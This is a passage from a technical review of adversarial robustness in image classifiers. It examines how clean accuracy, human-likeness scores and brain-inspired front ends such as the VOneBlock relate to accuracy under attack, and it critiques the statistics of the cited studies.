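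When the program searched for accuracy under the one-step attack instead, the designs it found had 93.86% clean accuracy and 23.18% accuracy under APGD. Clean accuracy was less than one percentage point lower than in the previous search, while robust accuracy was more than four points higher. Design also matters when size is fixed. Among 408 networks with the same number of weights, mean accuracy over all the attacks ranged from about 20% to 41%.

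Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, attribute another disagreement between surveys to different perturbation budgets. One earlier survey found that transformers, which relate the parts of a picture to one another, were more robust than convolutional networks, which slide small filters across it. Another found no difference. Liu and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against the budget for 55 ImageNet models. Among standard models, some of the more accurate, such as the transformers Swin-B (83.4% clean accuracy) and XCiT-L (83.0%), lost accuracy faster under AutoAttack as the budget grew. The plain vision transformer, ViT, resisted large changes best, though its largest version has only 75.2% clean accuracy. Which of these models looks more robust can therefore depend on the budget a survey uses.

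### Accuracy and robustness among adversarially trained models

The pattern is much clearer among adversarially trained models. Liu and colleagues tested 19 of them on the same 1,000 pictures, measuring clean accuracy and robust accuracy, here meaning accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The two are strongly correlated (r = 0.94, so R² is about 0.88), and each additional point of clean accuracy goes with about 1.8 more points of robust accuracy. A ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, is lowest on both measures, with 63.4% clean and 30.9% robust accuracy. Swin-L is highest on both, with 79.7% and 62.3%.

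This doesn't show that accuracy makes a model robust, because the models also differ in architecture, size and training method. Liu and colleagues tested the training method separately. They trained Swin-S, a smaller version of the same transformer, several times and added one technique at a time:

| Training of Swin-S | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 73.9% | 48.7% |
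| + random distortions of the training pictures | 74.5% | 49.7% |
| + blending pairs of pictures and their labels | 76.4% | 54.9% |
| + slightly uncertain labels | 76.9% | 55.4% |
| + averaging the weights over training | 76.6% | 55.6% |

Most of these techniques are meant to prevent overfitting, and together they raised clean accuracy by 2.7 points and robust accuracy by 6.9. A survey that included all five networks would show a strong correlation between clean and robust accuracy, but the training techniques would have caused both gains. The larger gain in robust accuracy agrees with the work on sample size.

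The 0.94 correlation also overstates how closely clean and robust accuracy are related in models trained against different budgets. Two ResNets in the survey have 67.0% clean accuracy, but their robust accuracies are 34.1% and 41.0%. The second is deeper and was trained against changes of up to 16/255. Another network of the same depth, trained against 4/255, had higher robust accuracy than the second under 4/255 attacks, at 46.7%, but lower under 8/255 attacks.

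### The cost in clean accuracy

To measure how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, Bunzel compared all 186 robust models in RobustBench's four rankings with five reference accuracies. Three are the best, the median, and the median of the top ten among published results for standard models on the same pictures. The fourth is the best accuracy published by the year the robust model came out. The fifth is the accuracy of a standard model with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average difference in percentage points.

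| Ranking | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Against the best | Against the median | Against matching architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 |

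CIFAR-100 has small pictures like CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. The differences from the top-ten median range from −7.50 to −27.19. The differences are almost the same whether measured from the best model of the same year or the best model overall, because researchers had published near-record standard results before most of the robust models appeared.

The last column is the most useful for judging how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because the other references also reflect differences in architecture. However, for 94 of the 184 models with a match, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related one. With exact matches only, the average gap shrinks to 13.96 points on CIFAR-100 and grows slightly on CIFAR-10, to 7.92 points for ℓ∞ and 4.04 for ℓ2. The standard accuracies also come from other teams, who used different training procedures.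 For some ImageNet architectures, Bunzel deliberately used the original published weights instead of newer ones from an improved procedure, which may understate the loss.

One robust ImageNet model is 0.39 points more accurate than its standard match, while another is 20.51 points less accurate. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those of 2019 to 77.35% for those of 2024. Over the same years the best standard accuracy rose only from 87.54% to 91.00%, so the gap between the robust mean and the best standard accuracy fell from 25 points to under 14. Newer robust models also use better architectures, so better adversarial training doesn't explain all of this improvement, but it does not look like the fixed trade-off between accuracy and robustness in the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

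Bunzel's figures also show both a positive and a negative correlation between robustness and clean accuracy. Among robust models, those that do best on one measure tend to do well on the other. The ten most robust models in each ranking have a higher mean clean accuracy than the ranking as a whole, for example 77.94% against 73.12% on ImageNet and 74.87% against 66.61% on CIFAR-100. But nearly all the robust models are less accurate than comparable standard models.

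### How pooling reverses a correlation

A survey that includes both kinds of model combines these opposite patterns. The table shows this with four adversarially trained models from Liu and colleagues' survey, each beside a standard model of the same architecture. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used the same four adversarially trained models in an experiment with human observers, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The zeros in the last column are an assumption, based on what strong attacks usually do to standard models at 4/255.

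| Architecture | Clean accuracy, adversarially trained | Under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy, standard | Under AutoAttack (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 77.3% | 0% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 84.3% | 0% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 86.3% | 0% |

The correlation (r) between accuracy and robustness is 0.999 among the four adversarially trained models but −0.40 across all eight models. On average, the standard models are 4.9 points more accurate than the adversarially trained ones on unaltered pictures and 53.6 points less accurate under attack. This difference between the groups outweighs the upward trend among the adversarially trained models, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

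The correlation r stays negative under each of the following changes, though its size varies. If each standard model kept 5% accuracy under attack, r would be −0.39. Clean accuracy was measured on all 50,000 test pictures for the standard models but on only 1,000 of those pictures for the robust ones. Using the full set for all eight models gives an r of −0.47. Swin-L is the only standard model here that first trained on a larger collection of pictures. Using a ViT-B that also trained this way, with 84.6% clean accuracy, changes r from −0.40 to −0.60.

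The choice of standard models matters far more. Suppose the survey instead contained VGG-13, VGG-16, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, which are older and less accurate, with clean accuracies from 69.6% to 74.7%. If their accuracy also fell to zero under attack, r for the eight models would be +0.73, even though the robust models are the same and none of the standard models is robust in either case. Neither correlation would show whether making a model more accurate makes it more robust.

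### Do larger training sets and more capable models help?

A better test is to make one architecture more accurate and measure how its robustness changes. Liu and colleagues compared standard models with versions pretrained on 14 million pictures in about 21,000 classes. Pretraining raised ViT-B's clean accuracy from 75.8% to 84.6%, and ViT also became more robust. It raised Swin-B's from 83.4% to 85.1%, but Swin became less robust.

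Training without labels also gave mixed results. Learning to fill in hidden parts of pictures raised ViT-B's clean accuracy to 83.6% but made ViT less robust, especially to larger changes. Another method lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.9% to 74.6% but made it more robust. In three of these four comparisons, accuracy and robustness moved in opposite directions. All of these models were still less robust than adversarially trained ones.

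A more capable starting point doesn't necessarily help adversarial training either. Swin-B reached 57.3% accuracy under AutoAttack when training started from random weights and 57.4% when it started from weights learned on 14 million pictures. Liu and colleagues also tried CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions. A ViT-B that started from CLIP's image network ended with 69.0% clean and 42.8% robust accuracy, while one that started from random weights reached 74.7% and 49.7%. They think adversarial training largely rebuilt the network and lost what CLIP had learned. This is a single result from one training procedure, so it is weak evidence of how well complete vision-language systems resist attacks.

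More accurate models do better against attacks designed for other models. In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made ten adversarial patches, small squares of pixels that push a classifier towards a chosen label. A patch covers 5% of the picture and is plainly visible, so the usual perturbation budget doesn't apply. They designed the patches to fool three older networks, including AlexNet, then tested 127 models on 5,000 pictures with the patches pasted at random positions and angles.

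Accuracy on the patched pictures rose with clean accuracy, though the correlation was weaker than with random patches. Across the twelve models that Pintor and colleagues report in detail and had not used to make the patches, r is 0.88. The most accurate of these had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, and its accuracy fell only from 83.8% to 77.4%. The accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 62.5% to 49.5%, although the patches almost never made it give the attacker's chosen label. Pintor and colleagues caution that patches made for other networks measure robustness only approximately, and that attacking each model directly would be more accurate.

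## Surveys of many models: human-likeness against robustness

Human-likeness might predict robustness even where accuracy does not, but surveys have found mixed results. An accurate model may rely on patterns that people can't see. A model that processes pictures as people do should ignore them, which would leave an attacker less to exploit. The broadest survey, by Hoak and colleagues, found only a weak relationship between average human-likeness scores and robust accuracy. Other surveys, each using its own measure of human-likeness, found positive, negative or near-zero relationships.

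### Average scores

Hoak and colleagues started with the 434 models scored in the Brain-Score library, of which only 240 were available to download. They dropped 96 of these, mostly because the models did not fit ImageNet's classes or because gradient masking interfered with the attack. Gradient masking also ruled out all seven VOneNets, networks whose first layer imitates V1. Most of the remaining 144 models are convolutional networks, and some had adversarial training or training that emphasises shape.

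Hoak and colleagues averaged each model's scores within the neural, behavioural and engineering groups, and compared each average with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They chose small attack budgets so that the models' robust accuracies would differ instead of all falling to zero. The largest budget, 1/255, is a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet. The table gives R², with the size of the correlation r in brackets.

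| Group of tests | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 0.094 (0.31) | 0.040 (0.20) | 0.029 (0.17) |
| Behavioural | 0.057 (0.24) | 0.002 (0.04) | 0.000 (under 0.03) |
| Engineering | 0.194 (0.44) | 0.074 (0.27) | 0.023 (0.15) |

These correlations are weak. If neural score and robustness both follow a normal distribution, then in a random pair of these models, the one with the higher neural score is more robust about 60% of the time at the smallest budget and 55% at the largest. At 1/255, picking the model with the higher behavioural score is no better than chance.

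The engineering scores correlate best with robustness, but they mostly measure how well a model classifies ordinary, distorted or unusual pictures. As in the surveys of accuracy, more accurate models have a built-in advantage at tiny perturbation budgets. This advantage shrinks as the budget grows, which would explain why the correlation falls from 0.44 to 0.15.

Accuracy also affects the seventeen behavioural tests that measure error consistency. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) show in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* that a difference in accuracy limits how high this measure can go. If a person is right on 90% of pictures and a model on 60%, they can agree on at most 70%, even when the model fails on every picture that the person gets wrong. Chance alone would give 58% agreement, so their error consistency is at most (0.70 − 0.58)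 / (1 − 0.58) = 0.29. A more accurate model could therefore score higher without making more human-like mistakes. Hoak and colleagues did not compare models of equal clean accuracy, so some of the weak correlation at 0.25/255 may come from differences in accuracy rather than in human-likeness.

The p-values that Hoak and colleagues report are consistent with a sample of about 115 to 120 models, not 144, perhaps because some models lack some scores. With 144 models, the neural correlation at 1/255 would have a p-value of about 0.04 instead of the reported 0.07, making it statistically significant, but the correlation would still be only 0.17. The p-values also treat the models as independent, although many are variants of the same few architectures.

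In their 2025 preprint, Hoak and colleagues had tested 118 models and found somewhat stronger relationships. R² reached 0.13 for neural scores, 0.071 for behavioural scores and 0.27 for engineering scores (correlations of 0.36, 0.27 and 0.52). The neural correlation was significant at all three budgets. A moderate change in the set of models therefore changed which results passed the usual significance threshold.

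### Individual tests

An average can hide a few informative tests among many uninformative ones, so Hoak and colleagues correlated each of the 105 tests with robust accuracy at each budget. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models.

Under the strongest attack, the neural test that best predicted robustness measured how well a model predicts the responses of neurons in V2, the stage after V1, to pictures of natural textures. Tests on V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, both later stages, did best at smaller attack budgets. Tests that use brain scans instead of recordings from neurons tended to have the most negative correlations with robustness. Among the engineering tests, tests of shape bias were the best predictors under the strongest attack.

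Hoak and colleagues conclude that robust models process texture more like primates do and rely more on shape. These findings are compatible because the V2 test doesn't measure how much a model relies on texture when it classifies images. Their preprint had described the best predictors as tests of a preference for texture over shape, but the shape tests give higher scores for the opposite preference.

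At low budgets, scores on some behavioural tests also had strong positive correlations with robustness. These tests use silhouettes and objects with distorted shapes, such as objects with rearranged parts. Such distortions impair recognition more in people than in most networks, and a model scores well if its recognition worsens as people's does. At larger budgets, however, many of the behavioural correlations were negative.

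Hoak and colleagues call the best tests "strong predictors" in their abstract, but the colour scale on their correlation chart ends at ±0.4. If no correlation lies outside that range, the best test accounts for at most 16% of the variation in the models' robustness ranks. They examined 315 correlations, and about 16 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if none were real.

Chance probably doesn't explain the strongest correlations. A strict correction for 315 comparisons would require a correlation of about 0.31 for 144 independent models, or 0.34 for 118, so values close to 0.4 would pass but the weaker ones would not. The best of 105 tests is also likely to show a stronger correlation in the survey used to select it than in a new collection of models.

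It is unclear which group of tests stays informative as attacks get stronger. According to the preprint, the neural correlations were more stable and the engineering correlations varied widely from test to test. The published version reverses this, but it also reports that most engineering correlations decrease as the attack budget grows, and the averages in the table decrease too. One possible reason is that the preprint used Pearson's correlation. A few models with unusually high robust accuracy can shift Pearson's correlation a great deal, but they have less influence on a rank correlation.

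Hoak and colleagues also drew a t-SNE plot, a map meant to place models close together if they have similar scores on all the tests. The robust models formed one tight cluster, while the fragile ones were scattered. From this they infer that a specific kind of alignment leads to robustness and that developers could optimise for it.

The plot doesn't support that inference. The method preserves close neighbours but distorts larger distances and cluster sizes, so a cluster that looks tight and separate on the map may be neither tight nor separate in the original scores. The plot also can't show why the robust models resemble one another, which could be because they share a training method. A stronger test would use the scores to predict the robustness of model families that weren't used to find the pattern.

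### A measure on which robust networks look less human

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, found a measure of human-likeness that falls as robustness rises. Spatial frequency is how finely light and dark alternate across a picture, so broad outlines have low frequencies and fine textures have high ones. To find which frequencies matter for recognition, the researchers added noise to grey, low-contrast photographs in one of seven frequency bands at a time. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories.

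Subramanian and colleagues found how much noise in each frequency band lowered accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. The width of this curve is the range of frequencies at which noise lowers accuracy. For people it was one octave, so the highest frequency in the range was twice the lowest. Among the networks, a vision transformer had the narrowest curve, at 2.3 octaves, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the widest, at 5.98 octaves, nearly the whole range they tested.

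Across all 76 networks, the width of the curve did not predict accuracy under a PGD attack, though most of the networks had little robustness to compare. Among the adversarially trained networks, those with wider, and therefore less human-like, curves were more robust. Three properties of the curve together accounted for 66% of the variation in their robust accuracy.

That figure comes from about ten versions of one ResNet-50, each trained at a different strength. With ten data points, three unrelated predictors would account for about a third of the variation by chance, so the figure is less impressive than it looks. Stronger adversarial training did clearly raise robust accuracy and widen the curve. But since the versions differ only in training strength, the training probably caused both changes, and the comparison doesn't show that a wider curve makes a network robust.

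Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that networks with narrower curves might be more robust, because people have narrow curves and resist these attacks. Results from their own networks don't directly support this. Hoak and colleagues cite the study as showing that frequency processing explains adversarial vulnerability, but among the adversarially trained networks, those with less human-like curves tend to be less vulnerable.

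The two surveys also show why weak correlations can't be chained together. In Subramanian and colleagues' data, networks with narrower curves had a stronger shape bias, with width accounting for 29% of the variation. Hoak and colleagues found that networks with a stronger shape bias tended to be more robust. Yet in the adversarially trained networks, robustness goes with wider curves, the opposite of what the two correlations together would suggest.

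### Different meanings of robustness

A survey can also find that human-like models are more robust because it defines robustness differently. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, analysed 491 vision models and reported that those with the most human-like internal representations were more robust to "natural adversarial attacks" and to changes in the kind of picture. Natural adversarial examples are unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. PGD instead searches for a small change to an image that fools the particular model, so a model could do well on these photographs and still fail under PGD.

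Sucholutsky and Griffiths' main finding was that models with very high or very low similarity to people did better at few-shot learning (learning a new category from only a few examples) than models in between. They conclude that alignment with people is often sufficient for good performance but not necessary.

*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) used deliberate attacks to compare 283 models on 1,000 pictures, and measured separately two properties that a single robustness score would combine. Perturbation tolerance is the average size of the smallest ℓ2 change found that altered a model's answer. Adversarial alignment is whether the attack changes the parts of the picture that people use to recognise the object. The paper identified those parts using maps from ClickMe, a project in which participants marked the informative parts of objects, such as an animal's face.

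More accurate models tended to be more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and tolerance, but attacks on them matched the human maps less well, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and alignment. The most accurate model, a large transformer called EVA with 89.57% clean accuracy, had an alignment of −0.15, so the attack tended to change regions that people consider unimportant. MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 78.98% clean accuracy, had an alignment of 0.38.

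The finding on tolerance conflicts with that of Su and colleagues, who found that smaller changes were enough to fool more accurate models. The two surveys used different models, and Linsley and colleagues included many recent transformers. Linsley and colleagues also used only three steps of PGD for each attempt, which can overstate tolerance, perhaps by different amounts for different architectures. A very small check with the slower Carlini–Wagner attack gave a similar pattern, but settling the matter would take a larger one.

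Image size may also have affected the comparison. EVA takes images of 336 × 336 pixels, while many other models take 224 × 224. Changing every pixel value by the same amount gives an ℓ2 distance 1.5 times as large in the larger image. But this can't be the main explanation, because the correlation was 0.72 when Linsley and colleagues measured tolerance in the ℓ∞ norm, which doesn't grow with the number of pixels.

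They then tested whether training could improve both properties. Their method, the neural harmonizer, penalizes a model during training when the parts of a picture that most affect its answer differ from those in the human maps. A harmonized ResNet-50 had about 61% of the tolerance of an adversarially trained one but was about 14 percentage points more accurate. Attacks on harmonized models also matched the human maps better than attacks on any other model.

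That better match is partly a result of the method, because the harmonizer trains a model's gradient to resemble ClickMe maps, PGD follows that gradient, and the test compares the resulting attack with ClickMe maps. The increase in tolerance is more informative, because the harmonizer does not train for it directly. Linsley and colleagues argue that people would be more likely to notice an attack on a harmonized model, or to be misled by it themselves. They inferred this from the maps and did not show people the attacked pictures.

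### Robust models and the monkey visual cortex

Qian and colleagues developed a neural measure that uses only the activity useful for telling objects apart. To compare boats and cars, for example, they find the combination of neural responses in a monkey's cortex that best separates the two classes, which gives each picture a score from "clearly a boat" to "clearly a car". They do the same with the activity in a late layer of a model. They then correlate the two sets of scores within each class, so the measure is high only if the same boats score as typical, and the same boats as doubtful, in both the cortex and the model. They average the result over all pairs of eight object classes and correct for noise in the recordings.

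The recordings came from V4 and the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that viewed 3,200 pictures, with 100 neurons from each animal.

| Compared with monkey cortex | Number | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The other monkey | 1 pair | 0.57 |
| Standard ImageNet models | 43 | 0.29 |
| Adversarially trained models | 9 | 0.27 |
| Models trained on larger datasets | 13 | 0.24 |

By this measure, robust models are no more monkey-like than standard ones. The difference of 0.02 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.05 among standard models. Adversarial training did make models much more similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.69. This could explain the cluster in Hoak and colleagues' plot, since models trained the same way can closely resemble each other without resembling a brain.

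Among the 43 standard models, similarity to the monkeys fell as ImageNet accuracy rose (correlation −0.70). Adversarially trained models are not more similar to the monkeys than standard ones, although this trend alone would predict that they are, because they are usually less accurate. Earlier work with Brain-Score found that neural scores rise with accuracy and then level off.

These results also fit poorly with those of Hoak and colleagues, who found that tests on V4 and the inferior temporal cortex were among the better predictors of robustness at small budgets. Some of those tests use the same monkey recordings as Qian and colleagues, so different animals can't explain the whole disagreement. But the Brain-Score tests also count neural responses that don't help to classify the object, and the collections of models differ. The value of 0.57 comes from only two monkeys, so it is a rough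 guide to how similar two brains are, and Qian and colleagues warn against generalising from monkeys to people.

### What a neural score can miss

The usual way of scoring models against brains may be too crude to reveal a relationship with robustness. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) examined scans of visual areas from V1 to V4 in eight people who had each viewed the same 515 photographs several times. A brain area's response to a picture is hundreds of numbers, one for each small patch of cortex, but much of the variation follows a few patterns that recur when the person sees the picture again. The first three patterns carried 88.6% of the weight on average.

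Nakamura and colleagues measured how much of these patterns a prediction recovers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predictions from another person's brain recovered 0.959 of the leading pattern and a weighted average of 0.868 over the first ten. The researchers then compared trained networks with networks of the same design that still had random weights. In 29 cases, both versions predicted the brain responses almost equally well, with accuracy differing by only 0.0024 on average, but the trained versions recovered more of the patterns, by 0.149 on average. In 21 of these cases, the trained version's lead was larger than nearly all the differences in recovery between human brains that predicted equally well.

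A standard neural score can therefore rate a trained network and an untrained one as equally brain-like, so a low correlation between neural scores and robustness may not mean that human-likeness and robustness are unrelated. The study is about how to measure human-likeness and doesn't establish whether networks that recover more patterns are harder to fool.

Random error in the scores would have to be very large to hide a strong relationship, though. If the true correlation between brain-likeness and robustness were 0.8, random error would have to make up about 85% of the variation in neural scores to reduce it to the 0.31 that Hoak and colleagues measured at the smallest budget. Much less error could hide a moderate relationship. The calculation doesn't account for scores that consistently measure the wrong aspect of brain activity, which more models or recordings would not fix.

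## Experiments that make models more like biological vision

An experiment can change one part of a network to resemble biological vision, leave the rest alone, and measure how its robustness changes, which a survey can't do. If human-like processing protects against attacks, robustness should rise even without training on adversarial examples.

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* that a network whose internal activity follows the brain's should be harder to fool with adversarial examples. An adversarial example looks the same to a person as the original picture, so the two probably produce similar activity in the brain, and the network should then treat them alike too. Stanislav Fort, who helped design a defence inspired by eye movements, thinks that adversarial training only corrects a network's mistakes one by one, and that the brain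 must have a better solution.

A change that makes a network more like the brain may also blur its input, add noise or restrict what it can learn, and any of these alone could make the network harder to fool. The most useful control is therefore a network with a similar change but no biological data.

### Matching similarities in the mouse visual cortex

Li and colleagues showed mice 5,100 grey photographs from ImageNet, shrunk to 64 × 36 pixels, and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in V1. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the neurons' responses were, on a scale from −1 to 1. The recordings were noisy because the mice saw most photographs only once. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the responses and used its predictions instead of the raw recordings.

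They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify grey CIFAR-10 pictures while also matching the mouse similarities. The loss was

L = L(classification) + α × L(similarity)

where L(similarity) is the squared difference between a pair's similarity in the network and in the mouse, after a transformation that stretches values close to −1 and 1. The weight α sets how much the match counts. Training could apply the match to any of five layers, and usually settled on an early one.

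Two controls used the same penalty with different targets. One shuffled the mouse similarities, so that each pair of photographs received another pair's value. The other took its similarities from a layer of VGG-19, a standard network. Li and colleagues attacked each network on 1,000 pictures and recorded the smallest change that altered its answer. The table gives the median of these changes on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, with the ℓ∞ figures also converted to brightness steps.

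| Similarities used as target | Smallest ℓ∞ change | In brightness steps | Smallest ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| VGG-19 | 0.0028 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Mouse, shuffled | 0.0030 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Mouse | 0.0034 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The mouse data gave the best result, but shuffled values produced about half of the gain. A network trained on shuffled values can't learn which pictures the mouse cortex treats as similar. It can at best learn to give every pair roughly the same similarity, and even this made it harder to fool.

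The gains are also all small. Every figure in the ℓ∞ column is below one brightness step, so the median attack would still be too faint for an ordinary image file to store. Li and colleagues report 0.029 for adversarial training, more than eight times the figure for their best network. They note that adversarial training targets ℓ∞ changes directly and can do poorly in other norms, while their penalty isn't designed for any attack.

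The mouse data helped more against random noise. At the highest noise level, the network with the mouse penalty classified about 50% of pictures correctly, while the ordinary network classified about 20% correctly. The same penalty did not produce this improvement when it used the raw recordings, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the variability of the neurons.

They consider gradient masking unlikely because attacks in the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many pixels change, worked equally well on all their networks. But the caption to their chart contradicts this, listing ℓ0 among the norms in which the mouse penalty helped. Better evidence against masking is that they used several kinds of attack and searched over step sizes and numbers of steps. The network also has no random component, which removes one common source of masking.

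### Replacing the mouse with pixels

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, asked whether the penalty requires neural data. They calculated the similarity of two photographs from their pixels by subtracting each photograph's mean brightness and measuring the angle between the two lists of values. Across pairs of photographs, this pixel similarity had a correlation of 0.83 with the mouse neural similarity that Li and colleagues had used.

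Replacing the mouse values directly with pixel similarity helped against random noise and the Boundary Attack, a black-box method that starts with a large change and gradually shrinks it. It did not help against adversarial examples made for another network. Attias and colleagues then simplified the targets to about 1 for pairs with pixel similarity above 0.8, about −1 for pairs below −0.8, and 0 for all others. Training with these targets matched the gains from the mouse data on all three tests. As few as 100 photographs gave some benefit.

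The simplified targets train the network to respond in nearly the same way to photographs with very similar pixels, and differently to most others. Mouse V1 may help for the same reason, because early visual cortex roughly preserves which pictures resemble each other in brightness. If so, the experiment by Li and colleagues is stronger evidence for making responses smooth in general than for copying the brain.

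Neither version protected a network against SimBA, a black-box attack that changes one pixel or one frequency at a time and keeps the changes that lower the correct label's score. Attias and colleagues used no white-box attacks, and in most comparisons they stopped the Boundary Attack after 50 steps, when it may still have been far from the smallest change that would fool the network. Their results show that pixel targets can replace mouse data in these tests, but not how either kind of network would do against AutoAttack.

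### A model of monkey V1 at the front of a network

In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* and built a model of V1 into the network. They first surveyed 30 convolutional networks. Networks that better predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 tended to be more accurate under PGD attacks. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

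Dapello and colleagues' correlation is much stronger than the 0.31 that Hoak and colleagues found for average neural scores at a similar attack strength. Dapello and colleagues used only V1 data and a narrower range of architectures, which may account for some of the difference. Their three adversarially trained networks also predicted V1 better than any of the other networks did, which raises the possibility that robustness leads to V1-like responses and not the reverse.

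To test the direction they were interested in, they replaced the first layers of a network with a fixed model of V1, called the VOneBlock, and trained everything after it on ImageNet in the ordinary way. The resulting networks are VOneNets. The VOneBlock processes a picture in three stages:

1. Gabor filters, which are small patches of stripes that fade towards the edges, measure how strongly each part of the picture contains stripes of a given width and angle. The widths, angles and sizes follow measurements of monkey neurons.
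2. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which keep only positive responses. The other half imitate complex cells, which combine two filters so that the exact position of the stripes matters less.
3. Random noise changes every response. Its variance equals the response itself, as is roughly true of neurons in awake monkeys.

The noise is large compared with the average response. Dapello and colleagues scaled the responses to match the number of spikes a neuron fires in 25 milliseconds, which averages 0.324. For a unit with that response, the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324 ≈ 0.57.

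Even so, noise of this size hides only isolated changes. If an attack shifts many units slightly towards the wrong label, the shifts add up while the noise mostly cancels, as in a linear classifier. So later layers must also learn to depend less on patterns that an attacker can create by shifting many units together.

Dapello and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 containing a VOneBlock to three other ResNet-50s: an ordinary one, one adversarially trained at 4/255, and one trained on images with harmful noise and unusual textures. The white-box column averages results across six PGD attacks, two in each of three norms. The two ℓ∞ attacks had budgets of 0.25/255 and 1/255. Common distortions include blur, fog and digital compression.

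| Network | Clean accuracy | White-box attacks | Common distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Noise and texture training | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| VOneBlock | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

The VOneNet performs almost as well under attack as the adversarially trained network. Its clean accuracy is 9.3 points higher, and training it doesn't require making adversarial examples. The front end also helped AlexNet and CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system.

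But the average depends on very small budgets. The VOneNet's accuracy was 61.9% at 0.25/255 and 30.3% at 1/255. At 4/255 it was close to random guessing, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Liu and colleagues' survey kept 30.9% under AutoAttack. The VOneBlock makes a network several times harder to fool than an ordinary one, but it doesn't protect against larger changes as adversarial training does.

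### Which parts of the V1 model matter

Each part of the VOneBlock corresponds to something in the cortex, so Dapello and colleagues could change the parts separately and retrain the network. The table gives the effect on accuracy in percentage points.

| Change to the VOneBlock | White-box attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn evenly, not from monkey data | +0.4 | −0.5 |
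| Filters for coarse stripes removed | −1.6 | +0.1 |
| Simple cells removed | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| Filters for fine stripes removed | −3.8 | −4.7 |
| Complex cells removed | −4.5 | +0.8 |
| Noise removed | −30.6 | +2.6 |

Without noise, the network's accuracy under attack drops from 51.1% to 20.5%, only about four points above that of the ordinary ResNet-50. Dapello and colleagues point out that the versions with and without noise predict the V1 recordings about equally well, so the measure that motivated the design does not reflect this difference in robustness.

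The first row of the table also fits poorly with the hypothesis. Drawing the filter settings evenly from a biological range, regardless of how common they are in monkeys, made no clear difference to accuracy under attack. A varied set of striped filters with noise helped, but the detailed match to monkey neurons seems to have added little.

Noise explains only part of the VOneNet's improvement. Dapello and colleagues added the same kind of noise to the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 and got less than half of the VOneNet's total improvement on attacks and common distortions. The V1 filters and the noise work better together than their separate effects would suggest, possibly because the filters spread information about a picture over many different units, so later layers can recognise objects despite the noise.

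### Attacking a network that makes random choices

Noise in a network makes its robustness harder to measure. PGD attacks follow the gradient, but a noisy network gives a different gradient on each run. If the attacker uses only one run per step, many steps go in a poor direction, and the network looks more robust than it is. Averaging the gradient over several runs reduces this error.

Athalye and colleagues had exposed this problem in earlier noisy defences, so Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step. At a budget of 1/255, this reduced the VOneNet's accuracy from 36.4% to 30.3%. A wider search over step sizes, with up to 128 gradients per step, brought it to 26.0% on 500 pictures, and using 1,000 steps lowered it by only another half a point. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 0.8%. Stronger attacks thus removed some of the apparent robustness at this budget, but most of it remained.

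Another test switched the noise off after training, during both the attack and classification. The network kept more than half of its gain in robustness. Since its output was no longer random, the remaining gain must come from what its later layers had learned. Without noise, a different white-box attack, which moves along the boundary between two classes, gave nearly the same accuracy as PGD. Gradient masking is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect at small perturbation budgets.

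*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2022) independently tested the VOneBlock on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255. It also tested replacing the block with wavelets, a fixed set of wave-shaped filters from signal processing that needs no animal data. In each case, a small three-layer network classified the images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
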